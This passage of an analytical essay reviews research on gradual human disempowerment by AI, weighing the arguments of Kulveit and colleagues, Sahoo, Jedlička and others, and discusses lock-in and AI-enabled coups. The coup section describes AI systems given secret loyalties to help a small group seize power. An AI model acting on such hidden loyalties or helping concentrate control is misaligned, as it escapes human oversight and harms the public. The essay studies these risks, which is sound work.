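*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that such changes could add up to an existential catastrophe. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. American households do about 70 percent of the spending in their economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Businesses therefore have to make things people want, and most people can afford those things because somebody needs their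 work.

AI might eventually do most of the work that companies and governments now need people for, including the thinking, and do it better and more cheaply. A company that insisted on human managers would then lose business to one that didn't, and a government that kept human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind other countries. As people became less useful, companies and governments would have less reason to serve them.

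Losses in one area would also spread to others. A company that grew rich by replacing its staff could spend the money lobbying against rules that protect workers. In the end, people might be unable to control resources or influence what happens, even if no AI plotted against them.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and soldiers and police sometimes refuse. If AI did all of this, elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and interpret the law. Protest would lose its force because the police could predict it and stop it early, and because the state would no longer depend on the protesters' cooperation. Marcuse exempted the general strike from his criticism of permitted protest because it disrupts the economy, but it would disrupt very little if nobody needed the strikers' work.

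Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil-rich states, which can live on oil revenue instead of taxes and use it to keep the elite and the army loyal. Oil states tend to follow this pattern, but there are exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kuwait had an elected assembly that could question ministers, though the emir suspended it in 2024. But oil states still need human soldiers, so the comparison may understate the problem if machines replace soldiers too.

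They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households spend 70 of it. If machines then increase output to 10,000 and households spend 210, households are three times richer, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 percent to 2.1 percent. Businesses would have little reason to care what households wanted.

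Relative disempowerment resembles engineered contentment, except that nobody is in control. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy, is not a form of soft control, even though entertainment might still be cheap.

The obvious remedy, taxing the machines and giving everyone an income, would solve an economic problem but give the government more power over people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue.

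Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence before it becomes severe. Economists could record the share of national income that goes to AI separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Political measures could include how complicated laws have become and whether voting and consultation still change outcomes. To slow the process, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. But these policies would reduce the profit from AI, giving companies an incentive to evade them and countries an incentive not to adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

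The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Soft control could contribute to this, but the outcome is collapse rather than a stable, comfortable calm.

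Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees "an additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually hand control to AI "in a manner that leads to our extinction". His estimate concerns pollution, depleted resources and war, so it doesn't measure the risk of soft control either.

### Changing what people want

People notice when they lose their jobs, and they may notice when their votes stop mattering. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that they might not notice losing control of their culture, because culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed people's idea of a good life, they would experience this as a change of taste rather than a loss.

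Sahoo describes three ways this could happen. AI could produce most stories, songs and news, choose what reaches people, and replace the friends, teachers and opponents who help them work out what they think. In the invented town, residents who once argued in the pub about the incinerator might discuss it only with chatbots. Sahoo uses the term "memetic capture" for the point at which culture no longer serves people and they can no longer tell that it doesn't.

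It is difficult to test a process that hides itself, because the absence of complaints would count as evidence for it. Sahoo partly avoids this problem by proposing an index that doesn't depend on complaints:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

The first three items measure how much humans still make culture, choose what spreads and talk to one another. The fourth measures how varied AI's output is. The weights w add up to 1. Citizens' assemblies would help set them and could impose binding rules before companies released new kinds of products.

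The index would miss some important cases. The officials in Zhanggong wrote their patriotic comments by hand, so the index would count their work as human influence on culture. The evidence that capture has begun is also weaker than Sahoo suggests. Sahoo says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics, but researchers dispute this. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no detectable effect on how polarised they were.

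### The argument in four premises

The case for treating soft control as an existential risk combines these ideas:

1. AI makes soft control effective.
2. AI removes what used to make it temporary.
3. Nothing outside the arrangement is left to change it.
4. The result is very bad.

The conclusion depends on all four. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that humanity could permanently lose its influence while surviving and even prospering, but they point out that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't support the others. People who hand decisions to AI have not permanently lost their influence as long as they can realistically take those decisions back. The paper gives no probability.

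### Would people stay quiet?

The persuasion experiments are weak evidence that AI makes soft control effective, since most of the effects faded and none of the experiments involved trying to prevent a protest. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. He argues that people in their scenarios mostly watch as society slides towards disaster.

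People have often fought technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. People also tend to want a freedom back when they feel someone is taking it away, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could provoke enough opposition to change how companies develop it, which he calls a "social singularity".

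Jedlička's examples of resistance are a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But the Luddites lost, and the British government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived effects, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. The Hollywood writers had power because studios needed scripts. The examples show that people resist while others still need their work, but not that they would win once nobody needed it.

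He also expects some people to defend the new order because their jobs or companions depend on it. A controller with many such supporters could tolerate a large angry minority. AI could therefore make soft control effective even if protests were common, as long as they never came close to changing anything.

### Would it last?

Soft control has often failed because its organisers changed sides, and rulers eventually die. AI could reduce both problems for rulers. Software has no relatives among the people being controlled, and rulers could instruct it to continue their policies after they die.

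Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse. In a report that 80,000 Hours recommends as the most extensive discussion of the subject, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI with human-level abilities would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to build institutions that pursued them competently for millions of years. Errors could be found by comparing copies of the goals, much as computers already protect stored files. The argument is about what would be possible, and it doesn't show that anyone would build such institutions or that whoever did would choose to keep people comfortable.

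Lock-in can happen without a ruler imposing it. Jedlička's example is the width of railway track, which a British law settled in 1846 after years of dispute. Once companies have laid thousands of miles of track, changing the width is very expensive, even if another width would have been better.

Skills can disappear in a similar way. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments that let AI make decisions would stop training people to make them, until they could no longer practically take the decisions back. Tocqueville feared something similar about citizens who never ran their own affairs. In Sahoo's simulations, people reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Those figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not evidence about real governments.

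The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will become unnecessary so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and workers who do that could still go on strike.

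Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how fast organisations adopt AI, so rapid improvements in the technology do not refute it. It would be much weaker if AI became good at supervising other AI, and it applies to the coming decades more than to the coming centuries. They still take structural harm seriously, writing that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as concentrated power and democratic decline matter more than a takeover by machines.

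The argument also has an internal problem, because rulers who no longer need people have less reason to keep them comfortable. Comfort might be cheap, since in the example economy, giving households the same 70 as before would take only 0.7 percent of the new output. But a rival state or company might want the land and electricity that people use, and a powerless population couldn't stop it from taking them. Anyone who argues that soft control would be permanent has to explain why the controller would keep paying for it. An AI system with a fixed goal of keeping people happy or a ruler who wanted to be loved might do so, but self-interest alone may not be enough.

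### Could anything change it from outside?

An arrangement that lasts has to survive every threat every year, and even small annual risks add up. If h is the chance that it ends in any one year, then

chance of lasting n years = (1 − h)ⁿ.

As an invented example, suppose that war, revolt and a botched succession each have a 1 percent chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime then has about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century. If AI removes the risks of revolt and botched succession, that chance rises to 37 percent. But with the 1 percent risk of war remaining, the regime has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if the total annual risk were 0.1 percent, its chance of lasting that long would be 37 percent. Thousand-year control therefore requires removing almost every source of change, including ones nobody has thought of. This calculation assumes that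 the annual risk stays constant, though a controller might reduce it over time.

Other countries are the most obvious check on this kind of control. The United States, China and the European Union already regulate AI differently, and Jedlička thinks this makes a single worldwide decline unlikely. If people in one country remained free and did well, people elsewhere could learn from their example, as Caplan expected future leaders of totalitarian states to do. Competing AI companies could also help by giving people a second chatbot to ask.

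Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition could push everyone in the same direction. If countries that hand more decisions to AI grow richer and stronger, those that protect people's influence will come under pressure to copy them. In the past, competition often favoured ordinary people, because states that wanted good armies and productive workers had reasons to educate them and give them rights. Competition would stop favouring them if machines fought the wars and did the work.

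Rival AI companies might also all make their chatbots flattering, since users tend to reward flattery. Competition is therefore better protection against one company's political agenda than against a practice that all the companies share.

This claim is the hardest of the four to defend if the controller is a single government or company, which would have to dominate or outlast every rival. It is easier to defend if nobody is in control and the same incentives operate everywhere.

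### How bad would it be?

Philosophers disagree about whether contentment without power is bad for the people who live with it. A separate objection is that, if the arrangement is permanent, later generations lose the chance of something better. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived as well as the luckiest people do today. If life never got better than that, most of the happiness people could have achieved would never exist. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might consider the same world a great success.

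A society that can't change can't correct its moral mistakes. If people in 1750 had been able to make their values permanent, they might have made slavery permanent too, and many free people would have been content with that. People today probably have mistaken values too, and can't be sure which ones. This is the best reason to think that permanent soft control would be very bad, because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of happiness.

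How bad this kind of control would be depends on what it locks in. If a council kept power forever but let residents do science, argue about ethics and leave town, most of what people value might survive. Much less would survive if the council also shaped every child's wishes so that nobody imagined anything else. Losing the vote is serious, but it may not be an existential catastrophe by itself, because that requires the loss of most of humanity's potential.

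### Do coups and open repression deserve attention first?

Some researchers think a sudden seizure of power is the more urgent danger. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group take over even an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace them. The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

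There are good reasons to deal with coups and open repression first. A coup could happen in a week, and the victims of open repression suffer more obviously than people who spend too long with a chatbot. The evidence that AI helps police prevent unrest is also better than the evidence that it pacifies anyone. And there are specific precautions to take, such as testing military AI for secret loyalties and making sure it refuses illegal orders.

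The main reply is that a coup alerts people to the danger, whereas they might never identify a moment to resist soft control. If soft control is easy to prevent early and hard to reverse later, waiting for clear evidence could be a mistake. But it would also be a mistake to move money from work on a well-understood threat to work on one that may never develop.

Some safeguards work against both coups and a gradual loss of people's influence. A rule that keeps human soldiers and officials in positions where they can refuse orders makes a coup harder and preserves part of the state's dependence on people. A successful coup could also install the ruler who later pacifies the population. It therefore seems reasonable to prioritize coups and open repression for urgent work, while spending less on measuring whether people are gradually losing influence.

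### If the premises are only partly true

The four premises can each be true to a greater or lesser degree, and different combinations justify different levels of alarm:

| What turns out to be true | What it would be |
|---|---|
| AI makes opposition somewhat weaker, but rulers still need people and can lose power | A serious structural harm |
| Soft control works for decades in powerful countries and makes them worse at correcting dangerous mistakes, but it eventually ends | A risk factor for other catastrophes |
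| It works almost everywhere, nothing can end it, and it closes off most better futures | An existential catastrophe |

A structural harm can be serious without threatening humanity's future. If chatbots drew people away from unions and local campaigns, workers might be paid less and more towns might get incinerators beside their schools. Ordinary laws and political campaigns could still reverse this. The first row requires the least speculation, but nobody has yet shown that AI has reduced opposition in this way.

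Engineered contentment could be a risk factor, meaning something that makes other disasters more likely or harder to survive. Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press, because governments that face voters and journalists have to act. China had neither democracy nor a free press around 1960, when a famine killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported excellent harvests. Fear kept people silent then, but contented people can also fail to give warning. If they trusted their government completely, they might not object to a reckless arms race or a badly tested AI system until it was too late. A controller that used managed dissent to collect honest complaints would be less exposed to this danger, at least for problems that ordinary people can see.

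Soft control would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if all four premises were largely true at once. If people can still organise, rulers still need them, or rival societies still offer an alternative, soft control could do great harm for a long time but eventually end.
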